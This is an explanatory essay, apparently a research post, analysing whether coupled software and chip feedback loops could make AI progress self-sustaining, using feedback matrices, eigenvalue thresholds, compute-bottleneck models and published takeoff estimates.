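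Suppose that making algorithms 1% better raises their yearly improvement by 0.3% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. The two effects can be added because both are changes in the same yearly improvement caused by the same 1% gain in algorithms. They total 0.8%, which is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The direct effect alone has rarely been enough to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues point out that its elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress there has required more and more research effort. For AI progress to accelerate without such growth in outside effort, the other loops have to make up the difference.

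But we can simply add the loops' gains only when all the loops improve the same stock. Chips are a second stock, because improving them doesn't make algorithms more efficient. They improve at their own pace, and we have to count the help they give to software research separately from the help that software research gives itself.

### Software and chips as two coupled loops

With two stocks, there are four elasticities. In this example, each loop has a strength of 0.7 on its own, and each link between the loops has an elasticity of 0.4.

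| | With 1% better software | With 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software rises by | 0.7% (a) | 0.4% (b) |
| Yearly gain in chips rises by | 0.4% (c) | 0.7% (d) |

These four numbers form a feedback matrix. Davidson and colleagues proved that acceleration in a network of research fields is self-sustaining when the largest eigenvalue of the network's feedback matrix exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI.

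If software and chips both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%. The matrix keeps equal improvements equal and multiplies them by 1.1, so this scale factor is an eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is 0.3, which applies when software improves and chips get worse by the same percentage. The larger eigenvalue determines what happens in the long run.

Gains compound even if an improvement begins in only one place. In the next table, software becomes 1% better than it would otherwise have been. If yearly gains then stay 0.7% higher, the software eventually becomes about another 0.7% better, which starts the next round.

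| Round | Extra software | Extra chips | Total | Total without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.40% | 1.10% | 0.70% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.56% | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 0.68% | 0.65% | 1.33% | 0.34% |

The effect of the original improvement dies away unless the two stocks are linked. When they are, the effect spreads to chips and back, growing by a factor of 1.1 each round. By the third round, it is split almost equally between the two stocks.

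Because software's own loop has a strength of 0.7, every 1% improvement in software lowers its growth rate by 0.3%, while every 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.4%. Software growth therefore speeds up as long as chips improve more than three quarters as fast as software. The same condition holds with the two swapped, so if software and chips improve at similar rates, growth in both speeds up.

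If the links were only 0.2, software and chips would each speed up only while the other grew more than 1.5 times as fast. That can't be true of both at once, so progress would eventually slow down.

In general, when a and d are both below one, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

Cunningham and colleagues describe 1 − a and 1 − d as the remaining gaps, which measure how far each loop falls short of sustaining an acceleration by itself. In the example, the product of the links is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the product of the gaps is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the condition is easily met.

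Loops that fall further short need much stronger links. If both loops had a strength of 0.3, their gaps of 0.7 would multiply to 0.49, so links of equal strength would each have to exceed 0.7.

### The help has to come back

Only the product of the two links matters for the threshold. Links of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same eigenvalue as two links of 0.4, so a strong link can make up for a weak one, though not for a missing one. If better software does nothing for chips, c is zero, the product is zero and the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.7, however much chips help software.

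One-way help is still valuable. The next table compares three versions of the example over ten years. In all three, software starts at a pace that would double it in 12 months. Chips start at the same pace in the two versions where they improve.

| | Largest eigenvalue | Software after ten years | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only software improves | 0.7 | 42 times the start | 37 months |
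| Chips help software | 0.7 | 508 times the start | 17 months |
| Each helps the other | 1.1 | 135,000 times the start | 3.7 months |

For comparison, steady yearly doubling would give 1,024 times the starting level after ten years. With one-way help, software ends up 12 times as good as it would without help, but its progress still slows because chip progress is slowing. The figure of 135,000 depends on the four elasticities staying constant for all ten years, which is unlikely.

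In the version with one-way help, software progress speeds up by about 4% over the first 16 months and then begins to slow. Someone who measured only the first year would see AI progress accelerating without extra spending and might wrongly conclude that it had become self-sustaining.

Three loops can also reinforce each other in a ring, even if none directly helps the one that helps it. For example, scaffolding could help finetuning, finetuning could help chip design, and better chips could help scaffolding. If each loop has a strength of 0.7 on its own, each link in the ring would have to exceed 0.3, the same threshold as for two loops.

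More links make the threshold easier to reach. If two loops each have a strength of 0.7, equal links between them have to exceed 0.3. If four such loops all help one another, each of the twelve equal links only has to exceed 0.1. This is the best argument for taking a mixed takeoff seriously even if every individual link looks weak. But a forecast for four loops depends on 16 elasticities, most of which nobody has measured. Cunningham and colleagues' model of economic feedback has five stocks (algorithms, data, and compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers), and so 25 possible elasticities.

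In both of Cotton-Barratt's examples, scaffolding with reflection and AI with chip fabrication, each part helps the other. Combinations of this kind can lower the threshold, but we don't know how strong the return links are.

One piece of evidence suggests that an important feedback link, from efficiency in running models back to efficiency in training them, is weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of efficiency. Better training produces more capable models, which can help improve both. Cheaper running gives a company more AI research effort for its money, but this helps training only if the extra effort keeps finding better training methods.

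METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this by giving AI agents money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speedup, diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop in which AI that is cheaper to run speeds up research is currently weak. The agent result comes from a single run on one task, and later models may be able to spend more money usefully. Still, if the link from cheaper running to training research fell to zero, AI could keep getting cheaper to run without that research getting any faster.

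The same mathematics applies to organisations. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that every laboratory can be below the threshold on its own while the whole field is above it. An advance at one laboratory improves the tools of another, whose later discoveries then help the first. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because competing laboratories often work on the same problems. A laboratory may copy a method it would have found itself a few months later, in which case the copying adds less than it appears to.

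### When strengths can simply be added

A simpler rule combines loops that improve different stocks. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give each loop a number, r, which is the number of times its output doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If the output goes back into research, an r above one means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

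The human population, for example, took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land and also invent better ways of farming it, so doubling the number of people more than doubled output.

For a combination of loops, they add the r values and check whether the total exceeds one. This agrees with the condition above, in which the links multiply, when all the loops supply a single pool of AI labour. Suppose AI research labour is growing at 10% a year and r is 0.57 for both software and chips. Software and chips then each improve by 5.7% a year. AI labour is the product of the two, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs, or 11.4%. This is faster than the original 10%, so growth is speeding up, which is consistent with the r values adding to 1.14.

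This is the same example as before. The links of 0.4 mean that 1% more AI labour speeds up research by 0.4%. If each 1% of progress also makes further progress 0.7% harder, then r is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57. The adding rule is much easier to use than the matrix, but it assumes that better software and better chips are equally good at producing research labour. It would overstate the combined effect if, for example, chip designers had no use for the latest scaffolding.

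Forethought concludes that software and chip technology could together produce an explosion even if software alone could not. Leaving aside any human limits on the process, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill very roughly estimate a 50% chance that the software loop is strong enough by itself, 65% for the chip technology loop by itself, and 75% for the two together.

The 75% figure is lower than it would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would already be 82.5%, before counting cases in which they succeed only together. But the r values are probably correlated, as the three authors note. If extra intelligence does little to speed up research, for instance because experiments limit its pace, every loop will be weak. Combining the loops therefore adds less certainty than their number suggests, because when one falls short, the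 others are more likely to as well.

### What happens above the threshold

An eigenvalue slightly above one doesn't produce an explosion straight away. At 1.1, each doubling of software and chips raises their growth rate by only about 7%. Progress becomes twice as fast after ten doublings, when both are about 1,000 times as good as at the start. At 1.01, that would take 100 doublings.

Burtsev notes that a system just past the threshold is hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't show that a system has passed the threshold, because in his basic model, more compute or more researchers speed up progress without changing whether it is self-sustaining. If a company tripled the pace of all its research in the example without links, its software would go through the same slowdown in a third of the time.

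In the example with two-way links, software and chips unrealistically become infinitely good in the fifteenth year. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years. This can happen because the model has no time lags. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time to go around the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which may better describe coupled loops with unavoidable delays.

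In Burtsev's model, delays don't change the threshold for a single loop, but they limit how fast the acceleration can build up. If one trip around the loop turns an extra gain of 1% into 1.1%, and the trip takes two years, the extra gain can't grow by more than 10% every two years. A shorter trip would raise that limit, but more money would not. The trip through new chips takes years, while the trip through new scaffolding may take days. Adding chips to a software loop can therefore lift the combination over the threshold but leave it accelerating slowly for a long time.

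The eigenvalue also describes the efficiency of algorithms and chips, which is not quite the same as AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms could improve faster and faster while capabilities did not, if each gain in efficiency added less to capabilities than the one before. For example, a model near the highest possible score on some skill would become much cheaper to train but no better at that skill.

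### Does the claim hold?

If no link is negative and the gains don't overlap, Cotton-Barratt's claim is correct. Each mechanism in the blend keeps all the progress it would have made alone and may get help from the others, so the blend reaches every level of effective compute at least as early as the fastest mechanism would by itself. The threshold can't rise either, because the largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries is at least as large as the strongest loop's own strength.

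The combination can be faster than its parts and still slow down, so this does not make a takeoff likely. With own strengths of 0.7 and links of 0.2, for example, the eigenvalue is 0.9. Every doubling then lowers the growth rate by about 7%, compared with 19% for each loop alone.

The condition that no link is negative can fail when mechanisms share a compute budget. Suppose a company could double its effective compute in a year by using all its research compute to improve training methods, or multiply it by 1.4 by using all of it to improve scaffolding. If the company splits its research compute equally, and half the compute means half the pace, training methods multiply effective compute by 1.41 and scaffolding multiplies it by 1.18. Together they multiply it by 1.67, which is less than the doubling the company would have had from working on training methods alone.

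However, halving the compute for a line of work usually slows its progress by less than half, because researchers run the most promising experiments first. With an elasticity of 0.5, each line of work keeps about 71% of its pace, and the equal split gives a 2.07-fold gain. If the company instead gives training methods 81% of the compute, the gain rises to 2.16-fold.

A company that can move compute freely could give it all to its fastest mechanism, so it has no reason to accept a slower blend. How much it gains from blending depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much the mechanisms help each other. If returns don't diminish and the mechanisms don't help each other, it should fund only the fastest one. But a real company may not know which mechanism is fastest, which is a good reason to fund several, even if in hindsight it would have done better to put most of its compute into one.

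Competition also makes the two-loop condition unreliable. If each mechanism slowed the other with an elasticity of −0.4, the product of the links would still be 0.16, and the inequality would appear to hold. But a 1% improvement in both stocks would raise each one's yearly gain by only 0.3%. The eigenvalue of 1.1 would describe one mechanism pulling ahead while the other fell behind, rather than a mixed takeoff.

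The claim can also fail when gains overlap. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computation and wastes 50 of them on duplicated documents. A training method that skips all the duplicates cuts the run to 50 units, a 2-fold gain. A scaffold that cleans the data beforehand removes two thirds of the duplicates and cuts the run to about 67 units, a 1.5-fold gain. With both, the run still takes 50 units, because the scaffold removes only duplicates that the training method would have skipped. The combined gain is therefore 2-fold, not the 3-fold gain you would get by multiplying the two.

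Overlap alone can, at worst, make the combination only as fast as its fastest part. The combination becomes slower than that part if developing the scaffold also takes compute away from the better training method. Scaffolding and finetuning probably overlap, and they use the same chips, so the claim is least secure for this pair. It is more secure for software and chips, which improve different things and compete less directly for research compute.

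## When would one component leave the others behind?

Cotton-Barratt expected a mixed takeoff unless one component turned out to be so fast that it left everything else behind. He did not say how fast that would have to be, but we can test for this exception using four conditions. First, the component has to sustain its own acceleration, or its progress will fade while the others catch up. Second, each cycle of its feedback loop has to be short compared with the time the other components take to contribute improvements to it. Third, it needs a lot of room to improve before it reaches a ceiling. Fourth, it has to depend little on the slower components. For example, software can't leave chip fabrication behind if its progress stalls without new chips.

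Software is the main candidate, but Cotton-Barratt divided it into three separate mechanisms, which are scaffolding, reflection and finetuning. A takeoff in which software improved much faster than chip fabrication could therefore still combine three of the four kinds of gain. On a stricter reading, one of those three would have to improve much faster than the other two, which is hard because gains in one can improve the others within days or months.

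Scaffolding has the shortest cycle. Ord says that designing a better scaffold can take seconds, compared with months for better initial training and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. But he thinks the very short loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of gains if everything else stayed the same. The experiments with self-edited harnesses fit this view, since much of the improvement came from fixing faults that an agent can fix only once. It is therefore more likely that software as a whole would leave chips behind than that scaffolding alone would leave everything else behind.

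### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the stock of chips stays fixed from now on, so all the growth has to come from software. Forethought cites an estimate of this size for recent years from the research group Epoch AI, though that figure includes growth in chips.

The growth rate is proportional to capability raised to the power p, where capability means effective compute relative to the start and p is the loop strength minus one. If the loop strength is 1.2, p is 0.2 and each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 15%. If it is 0.8, p is −0.2 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

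If the growth rate starts at g, the time it takes to multiply capability by F is

(1 − F^(−p)) / (p × g).

For tenfold growth a year, g is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. With p = 0.2, a thousandfold gain takes (1 − 0.25) / 0.46, or about 1.6 years. The last column of the table assumes that AI takes over the research at the start and immediately makes progress five times as fast.

| p | Thousandfold gain from tenfold growth a year | With a fivefold initial speed-up |
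|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 years | 4 months |
| 0 | 3 years | 7 months |
| −0.2 | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |

A new fab takes two to four years to open. Without the initial speed-up, the accelerating loop finishes before a fab started on the first day would open, while the fading loop takes long enough for new fabs to make a real difference. With the speed-up, even the fading loop finishes before that fab would open. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, they improve almost ninefold over 6.5 years but only 12% in four months.

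A component can therefore leave the others behind for a long stretch even if it can't sustain its own acceleration. Over a thousandfold gain, changing p from −0.2 to 0.2 shortens the time by a factor of four, slightly less than the effect of the fivefold speed-up. The exponent matters more for larger gains, and over a millionfold gain the same change in p shortens the time by a factor of 16.

Tenfold growth a year is a generous starting point for software alone. The training computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If software starts at that rate instead, every time in the table becomes 2.5 times as long. The fading loop then takes 3.3 years even with the speed-up, about as long as building a fab and long enough for several improved chip designs to arrive.

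So a lot depends on the size of the initial speed-up. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that it could be large, because they expect that soon after AI can do all of the research at an AI company, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If 1% more research labour speeds up progress by 0.4%, a fivefold speed-up requires about 56 times as much labour. That seems achievable if they are right, provided that extra labour remains just as useful when the supply of chips for experiments does not grow.

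### How much does training time slow the quickest case?

The four-month figure assumes that every improvement helps research immediately. This is roughly true of a better scaffold, but a better training method helps only after a company has used it to train a new model.

Suppose each training run takes three months and the next one starts as soon as it ends. Meanwhile, the existing models search for better software at five times the old pace and improve it 18-fold in the first three months. But the first training run used the software available on day one, so the model it produces is no better at research than the existing ones.

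The second training run starts with the 18-fold better software and ends at the six-month mark. By then, the existing models have improved the software 316-fold. The new model works 1.8 times as fast as they did and completes the thousandfold gain about three weeks later. The full gain takes 6.7 months instead of 3.9, and a model trained with the final software would arrive at least three months after that.

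| Length of each training run | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3.9 months | 4.9 months |
| One month | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| Three months | 6.7 months | 10.0 months |

Steady growth with the same initial speed-up would produce the thousandfold gain in 7.2 months. With three-month training runs, self-sustaining acceleration therefore saves only about two weeks. It saves more on a millionfold gain, which would take 14.4 months at a steady pace. But the training delay also adds more time to the millionfold gain, doubling how long it takes.

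*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months with a 100-day initial run and more than seven months with a 30-day one.

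Progress can keep accelerating despite retraining because better software can also shorten training runs. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can halve the length of a run and still put twice as much effective compute into the new model. It gives up some capability to start the next round sooner. The note's theoretical analysis predicts a smaller slowdown than its spreadsheet does because the analysis assumes that companies have already shortened their runs a great deal by the time the explosion begins.

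However, training runs probably can't keep shrinking towards zero. Ord discusses an early model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

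Now suppose a doubling can never take less than six months, because someone still has to make the chips. After ten years there have been 16 doublings, a gain of about 65,000-fold, compared with 32-fold from one doubling every two years. But after the third doubling, the growth is an ordinary exponential. Software growth would also become an ordinary exponential if each round brought the same percentage gain and training runs reached a minimum length.

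Ord considers such a minimum likely. He describes a takeoff in which growth accelerates while AI takes over research from people and the cycle gets shorter, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. Because so much depends on the length of the cycle, he suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report how long theirs takes, which would be a direct way to check one of the four conditions.

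### How strong is the software loop?

Eth and Davidson estimate the strength of the loop by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, one of their examples, OpenAI found that the computation needed to run leading systems at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers doubled every 20 months, each doubling of effort produced about 1.3 doublings of efficiency.

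This ratio is r from the adding rule, so a value above one means the loop would accelerate if AI did all the research. After looking at several kinds of software, Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. They argue that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed set of chips.

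Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates that each doubling of effort yields 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency, depending on the field. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust for several differences between past research and a software explosion, including progress other than efficiency gains. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

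A ratio of 1.2 is different from a loop strength of 1.2, the accelerating case in the worked example. Suppose again that 1% more research labour speeds up progress by 0.4%. A ratio of 1.2 then means that every 1% of progress makes further progress 0.33% harder. Subtracting 0.33 from 0.4 gives p = 0.07, so progress accelerates only slightly.

If growth starts at tenfold a year, with a fivefold speed-up and no training delay, a thousandfold gain takes about six months at the central estimate, three months at the top of the range and nine years at the bottom. Most of the speed at the central estimate comes from the initial speed-up, but nine years would give the chip loops plenty of time to contribute.

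The historical comparison may be too optimistic because it measures effort by the number of researchers, when the computation available for their experiments also grew. If some of the progress came from the added computation, more researchers with the same chips would achieve less than the ratio implies. Eth and Davidson name training time and the fixed supply of computation as the two major obstacles, though they think there are plausible ways around both.

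Data could also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that software progress largely consists of getting the same ability from less computation and less data, so an explosion need not depend on ever larger datasets, though it does depend on better data. Developers now draw on human writing, pay experts for examples and build practice tasks from software that people have written. None of these sources goes far beyond human ability, so AI would have to produce the better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, since reinforcement learning can already produce superhuman data. This argument is weaker for work that is hard to check, such as choosing good research directions.

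### Three types of intelligence explosion

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (Forethought, March 2025) distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the loops they need. In a software explosion, better software is enough to produce rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology. A full-stack explosion needs the chip production loop as well.

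| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room to improve, in orders of magnitude | Total room with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 5 | 23 |

These numbers are very rough, and the chances leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They suggest a conflict between two of the four conditions, sustaining acceleration and having a short delay. Chip production is the loop most likely to sustain its own acceleration, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes the loop above the threshold. But it has the longest delay, so it is the least likely to leave the others behind. Software has the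 shortest delay but is the least likely to sustain its own acceleration.

The table also implies a 40% chance that progress would accelerate with all three loops but not with software alone. On these estimates, an accelerating takeoff that needs hardware is almost as likely as a self-sustaining software loop. Even such a loop might start too slowly to outpace gains from chips.

Software probably has a head start as well, because AI companies can observe their own researchers' work and use it to train AI systems. Chip researchers work at other companies, and much of their knowledge passes from one specialist to another. Their tasks are more varied, and testing the results often requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

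The estimates of room for improvement are even more speculative than the chances. For software, Forethought gives both 12 and 13 orders of magnitude. The lower figure assumes that training the first AI as able as the best people takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses while learning. Matching the efficiency of human learning would provide five orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses that another seven might be possible.

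The difference between 12 and 13 is small compared with the uncertainty in that guess. The estimate of the limits came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve, then asking others to review the results. In an online discussion, one of the authors agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. A wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions, but it should also put more weight on a low ceiling, unless there is a good reason to think the error lies in one direction.

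Forethought thinks chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current approach, and by six if they came close to Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computation uses. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine using all the energy the sun gives off.

Forethought compares these numbers with past models. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, the remaining room for software improvement is worth about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The thousandfold gain in the worked example would be roughly one such jump. It is much easier for software to leave chips behind for one jump than for all four.

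### Why the lead may be temporary

A loop that reaches its ceiling stops contributing, however fast it was. If the fastest software loop in the worked example had room for only a tenfold gain, it would reach that ceiling in two months, and further progress would depend on slower loops.

One component could leave the others behind several times, starting within software. Forethought notes that developers could build and test some improvements to a trained model, such as better scaffolding, in a day. Once these run out, progress is limited by how fast developers can train new models. When better training methods run out too, further gains have to come from chips.

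In Burtsev's model, each gain becomes harder as AI approaches the limit of the current research approach, so any self-amplifying period eventually ends. He places AGI, meaning broadly human-level AI, halfway to that limit and superhuman AI at 80% of the way. In his second-fastest scenario, the settings imply that self-amplification ends about two thirds of the way to the limit, between the two milestones, and superhuman AI arrives 2.7 years after AGI. In his fastest scenario, they imply that it continues to about 87%, past both milestones, and the gap is less than six months. Without feedback, the gap is 72 years.

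These times illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, since Burtsev chose the feedback strength to produce different outcomes. A scenario with weaker feedback may be more relevant to Cotton-Barratt's exception. Self-amplification then ends about 30% of the way to the limit, well before AGI, but AGI still arrives after 13 years instead of 24. So even a short-lived lead can bring later milestones much closer. A new architecture or training method could also raise the limit and start another burst.

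The end of such a burst would be hard to predict. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion will continue. A software loop strength above one this year would be some evidence of further acceleration, but the loop could still reach a limit next year. It also helps to know whether the strength has been rising or falling.

In the gradual scenario, one of three that Forethought considers fairly plausible, the software and chip technology loops are together too weak to accelerate progress, so acceleration requires all three loops. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the long delays, but effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster. No component leaves the others behind, and Cotton-Barratt's mixed takeoff describes this scenario well.

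In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but slows after about a thousandfold gain, which might take four to seven months, as in the worked example. The hardware loops then drive progress, slowly at first. If chips improved only 1.4-fold a year, the next thousandfold gain would take about 20 years. If the better AI made chip progress five times as fast, that gain would take about four years. Software would have left chips behind for less than a year, and progress would depend on hardware for most of the takeoff's duration.

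In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and chip production so much that these two loops take over from software before progress noticeably slows. Software's lead is again temporary, but here it ends because software has sped up the other loops.

Better plans alone would not let the chip industry keep up in the rapid scenario. Even if it did all of its office work ten times as fast, building a fab would still take just over two years. AI would also have to provide capable robots or ways of making chips that need far less construction, and manufacturers would have to build the first of those robots and machines in existing factories. Software that is a million times better might make it possible to do this quickly. But if software progress slows after a thousandfold gain, a long wait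 for new hardware seems more likely.

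## When does the slowest component hold back the rest?

Software can outpace chips only if it keeps improving with few new chips. That depends on whether the inputs to AI research are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Gas and electricity are substitutes for a bakery because either can heat its ovens. Flour and ovens are complements, because ten times as much flour produces no more bread than the ovens can bake.

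Economists describe the whole range with one formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine research compute K and research labour L into total research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is very large, the formula becomes a weighted sum, γK + (1−γ)L, and the faster-growing input soon accounts for nearly all of the growth. If σ is close to zero, F is simply the smaller of the two inputs, so the slower-growing input limits growth. If σ is one, the formula becomes the product K^γ × L^(1−γ), in which the elasticity of F with respect to each input is constant.

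The next table shows how much total effort grows when only one input grows, starting from equal amounts of both inputs and equal weights.

| σ | One input grows tenfold | One input grows thousandfold | One input becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5.5x | 500x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 0.9 | 2.9x | 17x | 512x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
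| 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Zero | 1x | 1x | 1x |

When σ is below one, the input that stays fixed always limits the total, but the limit depends heavily on σ. It is 512 times the starting level when σ is 0.9 and only twice the starting level when σ is 0.5.

### Why progress can come in spurts

Suppose making a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of computation. If AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so the whole becomes about 1.8 times more efficient. Even if AI eliminates that process's computation entirely, the total is still 50 units, a 2-fold gain. These are the numbers in the 0.5 row of the table.

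Further improvements to the same process also help less. At the start, the process accounts for half the cost, so a 1% improvement in it makes the whole 0.5% more efficient. After the tenfold gain, it accounts for only 5 of the 55 remaining units of cost, so another 1% improvement adds only 0.09%.

Cunningham and colleagues use costs that add in this way to explain "growth spurts", periods of self-sustaining acceleration that end by themselves. In the following example, AI can improve only one process, which initially accounts for 90 of the 100 units. Each 1% gain in that process directly raises its yearly improvement by 0.5%. Each 1% gain in overall efficiency also makes AI more capable, which raises the process's yearly improvement by another 1%.

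| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total computation | Growth rate of that process (start = 1) | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3x | 40 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 10x | 19 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| 100x | 10.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Overall progress speeds up by a fifth, then nearly stops. Measuring only the process that AI is improving would miss this slowdown, because that process's efficiency is still growing at 92% of its original rate after a 100-fold increase. Tests of how much AI can speed up a piece of training code have the same weakness.

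A spurt can also end because the process itself has a low ceiling, as with the kernel that can at most double in speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in running models more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. If so, the early gains from automated research may be a poor guide to how long the acceleration will last. Acceleration that stalled could resume if AI learned to speed up architecture design too.

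### Does AI research need more and more experiments?

Researchers test ideas by training models, and a company with a thousand times as many automated researchers but the same chips can't run a thousand times as many tests. The extra researchers could still choose their tests more carefully, learn more from small ones and catch mistakes before a run begins. How much this can make up for the limited chips is one of the main disputes about a software explosion.

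In Whitfill and Wu's model, the answer depends on σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computation. If σ is above one, adding more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computation, and progress accelerates as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below one, the fixed supply of computation limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if better algorithms made further discoveries so much easier that a constant team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

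The estimate of σ uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how the companies' mix of computation and staff changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. A company that responds by buying far more computation per employee is treating the two as substitutes, while one that barely changes the mix is treating them as complements.

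The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily replace computation. But this version of the model counts raw computation, and an experiment on an AI model close to the frontier needs far more computation than it did in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

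The two versions' results differ because computation became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. In this model, better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, but they improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so the company can still afford only as many near-frontier experiments as before. AI systems that were better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small tests would loosen this constraint.

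The data are too weak to decide between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The second version uses the ratio of research compute to training compute to count near-frontier experiments, so this assumption in effect holds the number of experiments constant. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

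Even the estimate from the first version is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, the threshold that matters in their model. A value that close to one would still let research effort grow several hundredfold before it reached the ceiling, so a long spurt could still occur.

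Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the debate over a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and computation are complements.

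### Algorithms that need larger models

Computation can hold back software in another way, because some algorithms are much more useful at a large scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

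Researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions would give a 21.7-fold reduction, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold reduction, which shows that the gains overlapped.

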